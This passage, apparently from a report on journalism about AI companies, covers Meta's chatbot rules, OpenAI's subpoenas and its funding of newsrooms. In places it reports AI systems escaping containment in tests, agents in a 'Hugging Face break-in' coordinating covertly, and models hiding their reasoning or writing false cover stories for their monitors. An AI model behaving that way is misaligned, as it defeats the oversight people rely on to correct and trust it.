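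By the end of August, Meta had announced stricter training rules for chatbots that talk to teenagers, covering self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content. According to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta's AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, the change followed criticism from both parties and a letter from 44 state attorneys general. *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), from the senator's office, reports that Hawley held a hearing in September, at which Zuckerberg declined to testify, and then demanded chatbot policies from other companies. Meta turned over some of the material he had asked for.

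Reuters clearly caused Meta to remove the passages, since Meta said it did so after receiving Reuters's questions. The reporting also clearly prompted Hawley's investigation, because his letter opens with it. Its role in the new rules for teenagers is less certain. Markey had asked for restrictions before without getting what he wanted, and Meta acted only after the story brought in many more officials. The story was therefore probably necessary for the new rules, but it might not have been enough without pressure from senators and attorneys general.

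Later events are harder to connect to Reuters's reporting. In July 2026 Meta began alerting parents when children discussed suicide or self-harm with its AI (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). That may have been a late response to the scandal or one of many updates. In August 2026 Meta agreed to a child-safety settlement that Law360's *Top Takeaways From Meta's $17B Kid Safety Deal* describes as worth $17.1 billion and covering 29 states. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) gives the number of attorneys general as 51, including those of territories and the District of Columbia. The settlement requires changes to Facebook and Instagram and is part of a wider dispute about social media and young people's mental health, so it should not be credited to one story about chatbots.

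Congress had not settled the matter by the following summer. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described states writing their own protections while federal action remained uncertain.

The leak was also useful as documentation. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that internal rules like Meta's are some of the best documentation of how a chatbot can be expected to behave (Willison, 2025). He understood why Meta kept them confidential but wanted companies to be more open about such decisions. Meta withheld the revised version, so readers know less about the new rules than about the ones it abandoned.

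### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

NBC News reported in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (October 15, 2025) that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its court battle with Elon Musk and suggested that the groups had links to him. The groups called the demands far too broad and accused the company of trying to intimidate them.

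Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, had covered the dispute a day earlier, reporting on a viral post by Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a non-profit that helped draft SB 53. Calvin wrote that OpenAI had served him with two subpoenas in August, one for Encode and one for him personally. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding.

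NBC showed how many groups had received such demands. Seven subpoenas suggest a policy rather than one overzealous lawyer's idea. The count does not establish OpenAI's motive, because a company that suspects a rival of secretly financing its critics would send similar subpoenas whether or not it also wanted to frighten those critics.

The reporting had no clear effect on OpenAI. The company completed its controversial restructuring that month, and its subpoenas were still troubling charity leaders well into the following year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The only change directly traceable to the story was at NBC, which added a disclosure after OpenAI complained about who had funded the reporter. Tani (2025) noted in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI's frustration was not with the reporting itself.

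### Messages from the copyright case

Court files can show what a company's staff told one another in private. On September 17, 2026, internal messages from OpenAI and Microsoft became public in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had written that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were already "largely substitutive" (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'*). Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'* reports that employees had acknowledged for years that tools trained on news would probably replace publishers, leading to a "doom loop".

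The publishers also said that OpenAI had obtained more than 1.8 million Times articles, published between 1987 and 2007, from a collection licensed only for non-commercial use (Walker, 2026, *OpenAI Execs Hoped to Make “Gazillions” After Feeding Model Journalists’ Work*). The companies rarely publish this much detail about their training data.

These messages are better evidence of what employees believed than an interview would be, but the publishers chose which ones to quote, and reporters then shortened them further. Katz wrote that Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, had described the alleged copying as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". The longer extract that Walker quotes shows that Hecht was predicting that "millions of people around the world" would soon see it that way. Hecht may well have agreed with them. Walker attributes the remark to Microsoft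 as a whole, but one employee's prediction of public anger is not an admission by the company.

The case also shows how much more a court can obtain than a reporter, because a court can order a company to hand over records. In December 2025, OpenAI formally objected to orders to give the publishers 20 million private ChatGPT conversations (OpenAI, 2025). But court orders still depend on the company's cooperation. In July 2026, the publishers asked the judge to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs and hiding, for two years, that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

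Abu-Fadel (2026) pointed out in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* that the unsealed messages strengthened the publishers' position, but that their wider bargaining power still depends on the court. If the publishers win, most of the credit should go to their lawyers, since reporters only spread what the lawsuit had uncovered. News companies were covering a case in which they, or their competitors, stood to gain a great deal of money. Readers can correct for that by reading the filings, which are free on the website CourtListener.

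### What Axios learned about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, 2026, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The story is based on more than two dozen unnamed sources "familiar with the internal debates", who described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some people wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

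Some of these claims can be compared with public documents. Anthropic had disclosed a stronger unreleased model in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company used this model "heavily" for coding and other work and had no plans to release it. Anthropic's explanation was that it trains many exploratory versions that it never intends to sell. The disclosure confirms that such models exist, but not that Anthropic held this one back out of fear. The sources in November may also have meant newer models.

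There is good evidence that models are hard to contain. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) listed the Hugging Face break-in, similar escapes reported by Anthropic and Meta, and 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded during cyber tests. Containment has failed repeatedly, but this does not show that it is impossible, and Mills's sources also disagreed about whether it is.

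The claim about "many employees" is the hardest to check. Two dozen sources is a lot for such a story, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and Axios also spoke to people outside them. Worried employees are also probably more willing than others to call a reporter. But several people had already voiced similar fears under their own names. Coxon and Hubinger were among the three Anthropic researchers counted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and Fortune (2026) quoted one insider saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The fear is therefore real and extends beyond junior staff, though nobody has surveyed either company to find out how common it is.

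In the answers Axios published, neither company denied the main claim. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

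By early December, neither company had announced a change in response to the story. The safety requirements and the training delay came before publication, so the article cannot have caused them. But it put on record a debate that voters would otherwise have known little about, and it prompted a statement from Anthropic that reporters can hold the company to.

### Access, expertise and risk

Company press offices decide who gets interviews, early briefings and visits. In 2019 OpenAI let Karen Hao, then a reporter at MIT Technology Review, spend three days at its office. Her profile, published in February 2020, described a company that had grown secretive and competitive despite its promises of openness. Hao has said that OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years. She kept reporting on OpenAI by talking to current and former employees, and published a book about the company, *Empire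 of AI*, in 2025.

Her case suggests that a determined reporter can cover a company without official access, although readers then get less of the company's side. Other reporters who have to write about a product launch every few weeks may see what happened to her and hesitate to publish a critical article that could lose them interviews for three years.

Companies also need reporters less than they once did. Columbia Journalism Review describes a group of podcasts made by and for AI insiders, including one from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that has committed billions of dollars to AI start-ups. Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, which explores the technology with what the magazine calls "wide-eyed wonder", has more than 1.4 million subscribers on YouTube. An executive can reach a large audience there without being questioned by a reporter who has spent months talking to former employees.

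An embargo is a milder form of control, in which a company briefs some reporters in advance and they agree not to publish before a set time. This can improve coverage, because a reporter who receives a 200-page safety report two days early has time to read it before writing. But the company chooses who gets early access, and some embargoes forbid reporters to show the material to outside experts. The first stories, which often reach the most readers, may then contain little independent criticism.

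A company can also give news to one outlet first. In August 2026 OpenAI told Axios before anyone else that it was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The public needed this news, but OpenAI chose when and where it appeared, and came across as acting responsibly. The arrangement does not seem to have kept Axios quiet, since it published the employees' fears in November.

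Reporters make subtler errors when the material is technically difficult. Mills's sources said that advanced models were showing less of their reasoning, and that some hid it or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A model may write less because it no longer needs the intermediate steps, which makes it harder to monitor but not deceptive. A reporter has to understand this difference to ask the source whether she saw shorter reasoning or deception.

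Few reporters have the time to learn this. In *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism* (Filan, 2025), Hashim, who then worked for the Tarbell Center, a non-profit that supports AI journalism, said that AI reporters had far more stories they wanted to pursue than they could manage. He mainly blamed the news industry's finances, but also the speed of change, because newsrooms need time to build teams. His employer raised money to fix this shortage, so he had an interest in describing it, but the small size of the teams at large newspapers supported his view. He also thought that many journalists wrongly dismissed predictions of very powerful AI as marketing. Reporters who assume insiders are exaggerating are unlikely to ask them for evidence.

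Legal risk adds to the cost. An investigation based on leaked documents usually needs a lawyer's review before publication, and a newspaper that wins a defamation case may still have to pay for its defence. Large outlets can budget for these expenses. A freelancer or a newsletter with two employees may drop a true story because defending it would be too expensive.

A source often risks more than the news outlet. Companies can search employees' messages and compare who opened a leaked document. They can also use lawsuits to find out who has been talking to whom. According to The Decoder, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that OpenAI's subpoena demanded his communications with former OpenAI employees about SB 53, California's AI safety legislation. California law strongly protects journalists from having to name their sources, but an employee who confides in an advocacy group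 cannot count on the same protection. There is no federal shield law for journalists.

### Whether this amounts to oversight

On December 1, 2026, two reporters on the AI beat, Jared Perlo of NBC News and Rocket Drew of The Information, discussed their work and its obstacles on a Lawfare podcast, *Covering AI* (Drew, 2026). The episode's introduction credits them with a pivotal role in helping lawmakers, regulators and civil society keep watch on the companies. A serious objection is that a reporter, unlike a regulator, cannot demand a document, return every year to see what has changed, or fine a company that refuses.

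Reporting on AI companies is sporadic and depends on someone being willing to talk. Reuters obtained Meta's rules, but that revealed nothing about the equivalent rules at Google or OpenAI. Hawley's later demand for other companies' policies was closer to oversight, because he put similar questions to each of them.

Reporters' lack of compulsory powers matters less when publicity is enough to change what a company does. Meta deleted the worst passages in its rules before Reuters published its story, and OpenAI gave up its exit terms soon after Vox revealed them. Both companies could make these changes at little expense, and neither could easily defend the old rules in public. The subpoenas were different, because OpenAI had a legal argument for them and a lawsuit to win. Keeping a profitable model off the market would cost a company far more, so the Axios story is a much harder test of what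 publicity can do.

The bodies that do have compulsory powers often need someone to tell them what to investigate. Hawley had the authority to investigate Meta's chatbots before August 2025, but did so only the day after the story appeared. Official powers also have limits. Zuckerberg did not testify, and Meta handed over only part of what Hawley had asked for.

Reporting is therefore best seen as a way to alert other overseers, and only occasionally as a substitute for them. It works well when someone will share a document and the company is doing something most people find indefensible, but poorly for questions that need repeated measurement, such as whether a company's monitoring is improving. Nobody knows how often reporting misses a problem, because reporters seldom publish the stories they could not confirm.

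## What coverage of AI tells the public

Investigations like the one Reuters published about Meta make up a small part of AI news. Readers are more likely to come across stories about product launches, lawsuits or job forecasts. *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* (Simon, 2026) found that about a tenth of the coverage in more than 1,600 English-language news outlets from January 2025 to June 2026 mentioned AI.

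Critics of the industry complain that news coverage of AI repeats company promotion. Many technologists and investors complain that reporters are hostile, don't understand the technology or prefer stories about catastrophe. Researchers have tested parts of both complaints by recording whom articles quote, which risks they mention and how favourable they are.

### Whom reporters quote

The critics' best-known evidence is *An Industry-Led Debate*, a Reuters Institute study from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Researchers at Oxford studied eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets, combining counts with close reading. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to the institute's later article *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share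 from academia. The institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, adds that journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem it was supposed to solve.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) looks more closely at how sources relate to tone. Three graduate students coded 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. About three-quarters of the articles quoted someone from a company, and eight quoted an activist.

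In 52 of the articles, the only people quoted had a stake in the AI product because they sold it or had developed it, sometimes at a university. Of these articles, 71% mainly described benefits, compared with only 12% of the 41 articles that quoted nobody with a stake. The sources did not necessarily cause the difference. An article about a new medical scanner will naturally quote its makers and describe what it does well, while an article about a wrongful arrest will quote other people.

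None of these studies measured how often reporters check a company's claims. The 52 articles, a quarter of the sample, are the closest substitute, but an imperfect one, because a reporter can test a product without quoting a second source, and a second source may know no more than the first. In about a fifth of the 52, costs outweighed benefits even though every source had a stake, because the journalists added their own criticism. New York Times reporters did this far more often than Wall Street Journal reporters.

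More recent figures come from CARMA, a company that analyses media coverage for corporate clients. Its report *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) covers 6,006 articles published by 500 outlets in 45 markets in the first half of 2026. Chief executives made up almost half of the commentators, and coverage featuring them was the most positive. Academics were more balanced and often critical. CARMA also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries, who ranked academics as their most trusted sources on AI and chief executives among the least trusted. CARMA wrote the report for public relations staff, who have a professional interest in these rankings, but the finding about executives fits the older academic studies.

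### Mistakes about open models

Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek let anyone download the weights of some of their models, and often call those models "open source". The term comes from software, where it means anyone can inspect, change and share the code. Outsiders may have an AI model's weights and still know almost nothing about its training data.

*One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics* (Paris, Guo and Moon, 2025) examines how newspapers explain openness in AI. The study covers 223 articles published between January 2020 and March 2025 in four American newspapers, France's Le Monde and the English-language China Daily. One of the researchers read every article in full and sorted the passages on openness into themes.

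Of the 156 English-language articles counted, 146 used the term "open source" and only four used "open weights", which describes most of these models more accurately. The newspapers defined openness 92 times, mentioning source code in 35 of those definitions, weights in six and data in four. A reader could easily conclude that outsiders can see how such a model was made.

Some statements were wrong. USA Today reported that the DeepSeek app was "completely open-source", but the app is proprietary and only the model behind it can be downloaded. In 2023 The New York Times described Meta's first Llama model as software that people could freely copy and reuse, but Meta had given access only to academics, case by case, and had demanded the removal of leaked copies.

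The newspapers also concentrated on a few models. Llama appeared as an example of an open model in 77 articles, DeepSeek in 64 and Mistral in 37, while no other model appeared in more than 16. Paris and colleagues thought that American newspapers quoted Meta too often and that French newspapers quoted Mistral too often. Two-thirds of the articles mentioned a way that openness benefits society, but only a third mentioned a risk. China Daily, which is not independent of the Chinese state, was consistently favourable towards openness and never mentioned that people disagree about it.

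These mistakes support the complaint that reporters have weak technical knowledge. They also tend to help the companies, because "open source" suggests a transparency that most of these models lack. But a few articles accused companies of "openwashing", which means using the label too loosely.

### Which risks, and in what tone

News coverage of AI describes harms other than catastrophe. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find and classify the harms described in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They checked samples of its output against their own judgement. Each article could describe several harms.

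Among the American articles, 37% described social, economic or environmental harm and 31% described deliberate misuse, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 20%, as did failures and dangers of the AI systems themselves. This last category includes both fears of human extinction and reports that a chatbot's safeguards are easy to break. Across all six countries, only 9% of the articles covered over-reliance on AI and loss of human control over decisions.

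Outlets with different politics sometimes meant different things by the same risk. Right-leaning American outlets covered misuse most, in 43% of their articles, compared with 36% for left-leaning outlets. Some of the right-leaning articles expressed concern about government efforts to "make AI woke", while left-leaning outlets wrote about AI spreading far-right content. In covering the safety of AI systems, left-leaning outlets tended to describe unreliable products, and right-leaning outlets tended to describe mass harm or extinction. The sample excludes most subscription journalism because Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a sixth of the articles they had identified.

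A count of negative articles cannot show that reporters are hostile to AI without a baseline. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) provides one by comparing 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects. The AI articles were published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models assessed the tone of each article and the lesson it conveyed.

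Piper and Pearman estimate that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But 41% of North American articles on other subjects were also negative, so reporters there were gentler on AI than on other things they covered. The comparison articles came from the same keyword search and may not represent all news, but they make it hard to argue that reporters are especially hostile to AI. North American articles also drew cautionary lessons more often than those from other regions, by 15 percentage points, but the gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for the general difference in tone.

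Coverage has since become more critical. Sanchis found that 47% of articles were positive in the first half of 2026, down from 57% in 2025, while the negative share grew by 15 points. Subjects of criticism included military use, cybercrime, misinformation, lawsuits and job losses, and the criticism came before the Hugging Face break-in in July. Positive articles still outnumbered negative ones. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports a similar balance in 498 hand-coded articles about AI in Danish companies, with 47% classed as positive and 32% as neutral.

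### What these counts say about accuracy

An article's tone, whether enthusiastic or alarming, does not show whether it is accurate. To show that coverage is too positive, a researcher would have to compare it with the facts, and none of the studies of tone attempts this. Paris and colleagues could identify errors because a model's licence and published files are a matter of record, but no such record exists for a claim that a model will soon replace accountants.

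Caution about company claims can also lead reporters to underestimate a technology. The articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied are a good example. Very few made grand claims for AI, more than half mentioned its technical shortcomings, and only five of the 208 raised the possibility of mass job losses. This coverage seems sober and may have accurately described the products then on sale. But ChatGPT came out less than six months after the sample ended, and someone who had read all 208 articles would have been poorly prepared for it.

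Content studies cannot count stories that nobody wrote, such as those about incidents a company kept quiet. They also lag behind the news. Only Simon, CARMA and the Danish researchers looked at coverage published after March 2025, so most of these studies miss the events that have dominated AI news in 2026.

### Companies and investors with their own audience

A company that dislikes its press coverage can publish its own account. Frontier AI companies announce models, answer critics and disclose incidents on their websites, and reporters often have to start from those posts. Companies can also buy newspaper space, as Meta did in 2024 when it paid for a post in The New York Times arguing that open models were "a path for all". Sanchis found that podcasts had become an important way for executives to explain their views at length.

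Investors run some of the most prominent shows. Four venture capitalists host *All-In*, which favours rapid, unregulated development of AI. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz produces *The a16z Show*, which the firm describes as a discussion of ideas in technology "with the people building it". Listeners can learn a lot from those people, but many run companies whose value depends on how the public sees AI. The show sometimes invites critics. In *Balaji and Taylor Lorenz on AI and Media*, a technologist debated privacy and the role of journalism with a journalist he had quarrelled with in public.

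On April 2, 2026, OpenAI bought *TBPN*, a live show about technology and business that runs for three hours every weekday. The companies did not disclose the terms. Columbia Journalism Review puts the price at more than $100 million, and Drop Media's *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN to expand AI industry dialogue* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that put it in the hundreds of millions. Even the lower figure is at least twenty times the show's 2025 advertising revenue of about $5 million.

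Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to wind down the show's advertising, so it probably did not buy *TBPN* for that revenue. The show had 58,000 subscribers on YouTube, according to Net Influencer (2026), and also appears elsewhere. That was not a mass audience, but many people in the industry watched the show, and its guests had included Mark Zuckerberg and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

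In a staff memo that OpenAI (2026) published, the executive Fidji Simo wrote that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us". She promised that *TBPN* would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, and said the agreement protected this independence. Sam Altman wrote that he did not expect the hosts to go easier on the company.

The promise may not be enough. *TBPN* reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, whose job is to promote the company's interests. Simo also wanted to use the team's marketing talent outside the show. Without advertisers, the hosts depend on OpenAI for money, and they may hesitate to report something that would damage it even if nobody tells them not to. Axios doubted that executives from rival companies would still agree to interviews.

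The show already had close ties to its subjects before the sale. One host, John Coogan, said that Altman had invested in his first company and that they had known each other for about 13 years. Coogan had also spent a long time at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, according to Newcomer's *The TRUTH about VC Media*. A commentary in Fortune (2026) accepted that the concern about a conflict of interest was valid but argued that a technology company can own good media if it is committed to editorial quality. That is possible, and counting *TBPN*'s guests and its criticisms of OpenAI before and after the sale would be a reasonable test.

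### The same events on different programmes

Columbia Journalism Review describes how these shows handled two of the biggest AI stories of 2026. Three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning of human extinction, *All-In* released an episode titled "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" (a psyop is an operation to manipulate public opinion). One host, Chamath Palihapitiya, suggested that Coxon was part of an effort to sink the AI industry. Another, Jason Calacanis, wondered whether Coxon was "a rogue agent". David Sacks said that the groups behind such warnings ultimately wanted a federal department of AI.

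Sacks asked a good question about Coxon's evidence, but Axios did more to help its readers answer it, because it interviewed Coxon and reported both what he feared and what he had not seen at Anthropic.

The shows and the general press also treated the Hugging Face break-in differently. Dwarkesh Patel gave a monologue on how the AI agents had turned an internal system into a message board, and compared this to Philip II of Macedon building the army that his son Alexander led into Persia. On *TBPN*, the host Jordi Hays talked about the market for security products. KQED and Mission Local, two news organisations in San Francisco, asked whether California law had required OpenAI to report the attack and why it had not.

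Patel's explanation was useful because agents that can coordinate in secret are harder to control, and few general news stories have room for that much detail. But according to the Review, he was less interested in the legal questions and the public's alarm. The Review is a magazine about journalism, so it is not neutral in a quarrel between technologists and the press, and it chose a few remarks from many hours of talk. The contrast in subject matter is still clear.

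### Promotion or hostility

The content studies support the critics on sources. A large share of the quotations come from company executives, and articles that quote only people with a vested interest are mostly favourable. They give less support to the charge of hype, at least in leading newspapers. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises research on The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. The coverage was more critical than earlier researchers had assumed, but it presented AI as inevitable. João Magalhães, who co-wrote the study, argues that this portrayal serves large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who reject the way those companies are introducing AI.

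Technologists' complaints about technical errors in AI coverage are better supported than their complaints about hostility. Zachary Lipton, a professor of machine learning quoted in *Dream machine* (2026), called media coverage of AI "sensationalised crap". The confusion over open models suggests he had a point about quality, though "crap" is too harsh for newspapers that also explained openwashing correctly. The evidence for hostility is weak, because North American reporters are negative about most things and were less negative about AI.

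The studies also offer little support for the claim that reporters are drawn to catastrophe. They found far more articles about economic harm, misuse and discrimination than about catastrophe. However, Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites research from early 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, that found many sensational headlines. The balance may have shifted again in 2026, but many of the gravest warnings now come from the companies' own staff. A reporter who repeats such a warning without asking for evidence commits both faults, spreading alarm and relying on an industry source.

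Some critics fear that stories about extinction distract people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits. Those who read about catastrophe remained concerned about present harms. The experiments measured the effect on readers, so they could not show whether newsrooms that focus on one kind of story neglect the other.

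Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, two technology journalists, started a podcast with NPR in October 2026 that tries to avoid both panic and promotion. They call their approach "AI realism", according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026). They take warnings from company staff seriously but argue that journalism that offers only panic leaves people feeling hopeless. For the second episode, they invited two of the safety researchers OpenAI had fired. An interview lets listeners hear the researchers' side at length, but someone still has to check it against OpenAI's records, which the company has not released.

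## Who pays for and owns the outlets that cover AI

News outlets that cover AI companies also take money from those companies, from donors who worry about AI, and from owners with large investments in it. Many outlets are too short of money to be selective about where it comes from. News Machines, a newsletter on AI and journalism, cites figures from Northwestern University's Medill School showing that 136 American newspapers closed in a single year and that about 50 million Americans have little or no access to local news.

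Arguments about this money often confuse having a conflict of interest, disclosing it, and letting it change the coverage. An outlet has a conflict if a funder or owner stands to gain or lose from what it publishes, even if every article is fair. Anyone can read an article to check whether it discloses the conflict, but it is much harder to find out whether the money changed the coverage.

### Licensing deals

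In a licensing deal, an AI company pays a news publisher for the right to train models on its articles, quote them in answers to users, or both. Publishers rarely reveal the price. The Wall Street Journal reported both sums in the table, including the one for its parent company.

| Publisher | AI company | Date | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | OpenAI | July 2023 | OpenAI can use part of the text archive; the agency gets access to OpenAI's technology |
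| Axel Springer, owner of Politico and Business Insider | OpenAI | December 2023 | ChatGPT can summarise articles, including some behind a paywall |
| Financial Times | OpenAI | April 2024 | ChatGPT can show summaries and quotations with links |
| News Corp, owner of The Wall Street Journal | OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products |
| The New York Times | Amazon | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |

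These payments are small compared with the revenue of the largest publishers. News Corp's deal is worth about $50 million a year, well under 1% of its revenue, and Amazon's payments to the Times are about 1% of the Times's revenue. Either publisher could keep operating without its contract, but a smaller outlet might rely on such money to pay for a whole team.

A newspaper manager who hopes an AI company will renew its contract may assign fewer reporters to investigate that company, even if no one there asks for it. This is more likely than the company threatening not to renew because it disliked an article, since the newspaper could report the threat.

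Some evidence counts against a strong effect on coverage. The Wall Street Journal's parent company was earning money from OpenAI when the newspaper broke the story that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, and when it reported why OpenAI had allegedly dismissed three safety staff in October 2026. Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, less than two weeks before its parent, Vox Media, announced a licensing deal with the company. Vox continued to publish criticism of OpenAI and disclosed the deal in its articles.

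The Atlantic and Vox Media announced deals with OpenAI on the same day. Damon Beres, a senior editor at The Atlantic, soon criticised its agreement in the magazine under the headline "A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI". Staff unions at both companies complained that managers had told them too little about the terms. Managers at these outlets let journalists criticise a business partner in public, but outsiders cannot tell whether an editor elsewhere dropped a story idea because of such a deal.

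### Axios and OpenAI

Axios has a closer relationship with OpenAI than most publishers do. Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (August 2026) describes a three-year deal under which OpenAI pays to start 13 local newsletters and gives Axios staff free credits for its tools. In return, OpenAI can train its models on Axios articles that aren't behind a paywall.

Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, defends the deal as an ordinary sale. "If that payment feels like it's a fair transaction price, you say yes," he told the magazine. He also wants to test whether AI can do everything a local newsroom needs except the journalism, so that a very small team can cover its costs. Critics objected that a company worth $852 billion was deciding which local news outlets succeed and which fail while improving its reputation.

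Early in 2026, Robert Sanchez, a 49-year-old Colorado journalist who had lived through layoffs and buyouts, saw an advertisement for a writer to produce two of the newsletters, for Douglas and Arapahoe counties. According to the magazine, he saw the job as a life raft. Refusing OpenAI's money would have kept Axios free of this conflict, but the two counties might have had one fewer reporter.

The conflict of interest is more direct than in most licensing deals, because OpenAI's money pays for particular newsletters. After the three years, Axios will have to find other money for any newsletters that don't cover their costs. Local reporters cover planning disputes, which increasingly involve data centres, so one of these writers could be reporting on a data centre that OpenAI intends to use.

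VandeHei might well be enthusiastic about AI even without the deal, which makes the effect of the money harder to isolate. At an OpenAI event in March he said that "AI will save local news", and he has called AI a better writer and editor than anyone at his company.

The deal did not stop Axios from publishing its November report on employees' fears. OpenAI also gave Axios the August exclusive about Astra's delay. This is poor evidence of favouritism, because OpenAI had an obvious reason to pick an outlet popular with officials and executives. Still, any outlet that receives an exclusive from a company that funds it should disclose the funding in the story.

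### OpenAI's grants to newsrooms

OpenAI also gives money to newsrooms without asking for their articles in return. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. Not counting several large one-off gifts, he puts its cash grants to US newsrooms over the past few years at $25 million, many times what Microsoft or Google gave. Anthropic had not begun making such grants by October 2026.

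OpenAI's grants reach newsrooms through its People-First AI Fund and through two non-profits, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute. Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the non-profit investigative newsroom ProPublica, discloses that he occasionally consults for both the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute.

The Lenfest programme is the best documented. According to Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program* (2024), OpenAI and Microsoft each promised $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits for their products. The cash was to pay for a two-year AI specialist at each of several newsrooms, starting with five that included The Seattle Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer. Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026) reports that OpenAI funded the next round alone in September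 2026, again half in cash and half in credits. Credits probably cost the company less than their face value, and they also win it customers.

This money mostly helps newsrooms use AI, so it gives OpenAI no direct say over their reporting on AI. Ben Werdmuller took part in the programme as ProPublica's senior director of technology and hired two of the specialists. In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (Werdmuller, 2026), he writes that he never felt he had to give up the "extremely careful approach" that suits a newsroom like ProPublica. His account is more persuasive because he says he is far from an "AI fanboy", but as a technology director he cannot speak for the reporters who cover AI companies.

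Tofel wants newsrooms that accept OpenAI's money to be aware of the company's interests. He thinks OpenAI almost certainly sees the grants as marketing, and perhaps as a way to weaken demands for regulation or taxes. OpenAI is also fighting publishers in the copyright cases. The sums matter far more to the newsrooms than to OpenAI, which paid at least four times as much for the talk show *TBPN* as it had given all these newsrooms in cash.

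He also expects the money to stop. Facebook was once a significant funder of news but later sharply cut the news its users saw. Google, in his view, largely lost interest when it saw too little gratitude and growing support for regulation, especially in Canada. A newsroom that pays permanent staff with OpenAI's grants could face layoffs for reasons unrelated to its work.

Tofel would still take the grants. A newsroom that vets donors for their politics or business practices invites doubt about whether it can cover the rejected ones fairly, and it implicitly endorses those it accepts. He says that at ProPublica he would have taken money from the Koch family's interests, which are best known for funding conservative and libertarian causes. He adds that almost every major donor's fortune comes from a corporation.

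This is a good argument against political blacklists, but it is weaker when the donor is a major subject of a newsroom's coverage and is also fighting the news industry in court. Tofel partly answers the objection by asking recipients to spend correspondingly more on holding AI companies to account. He has seen many editors stay independent of their funders but warns that bigger grants make it more tempting "not to bite the hand offering it". He wants journalists to point out one another's compromises.

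### The Tarbell Center and its backers

Other donors pay for reporting on AI because they think the technology is dangerous. The main recipient is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which started in 2022. It trains reporters in AI for three months and then pays them to work in a newsroom for nine months. Host newsrooms have included Time, Bloomberg, The Verge, NBC News and CBS News. The center's *Fellowship* page lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, and up to $135,000 for experienced journalists.

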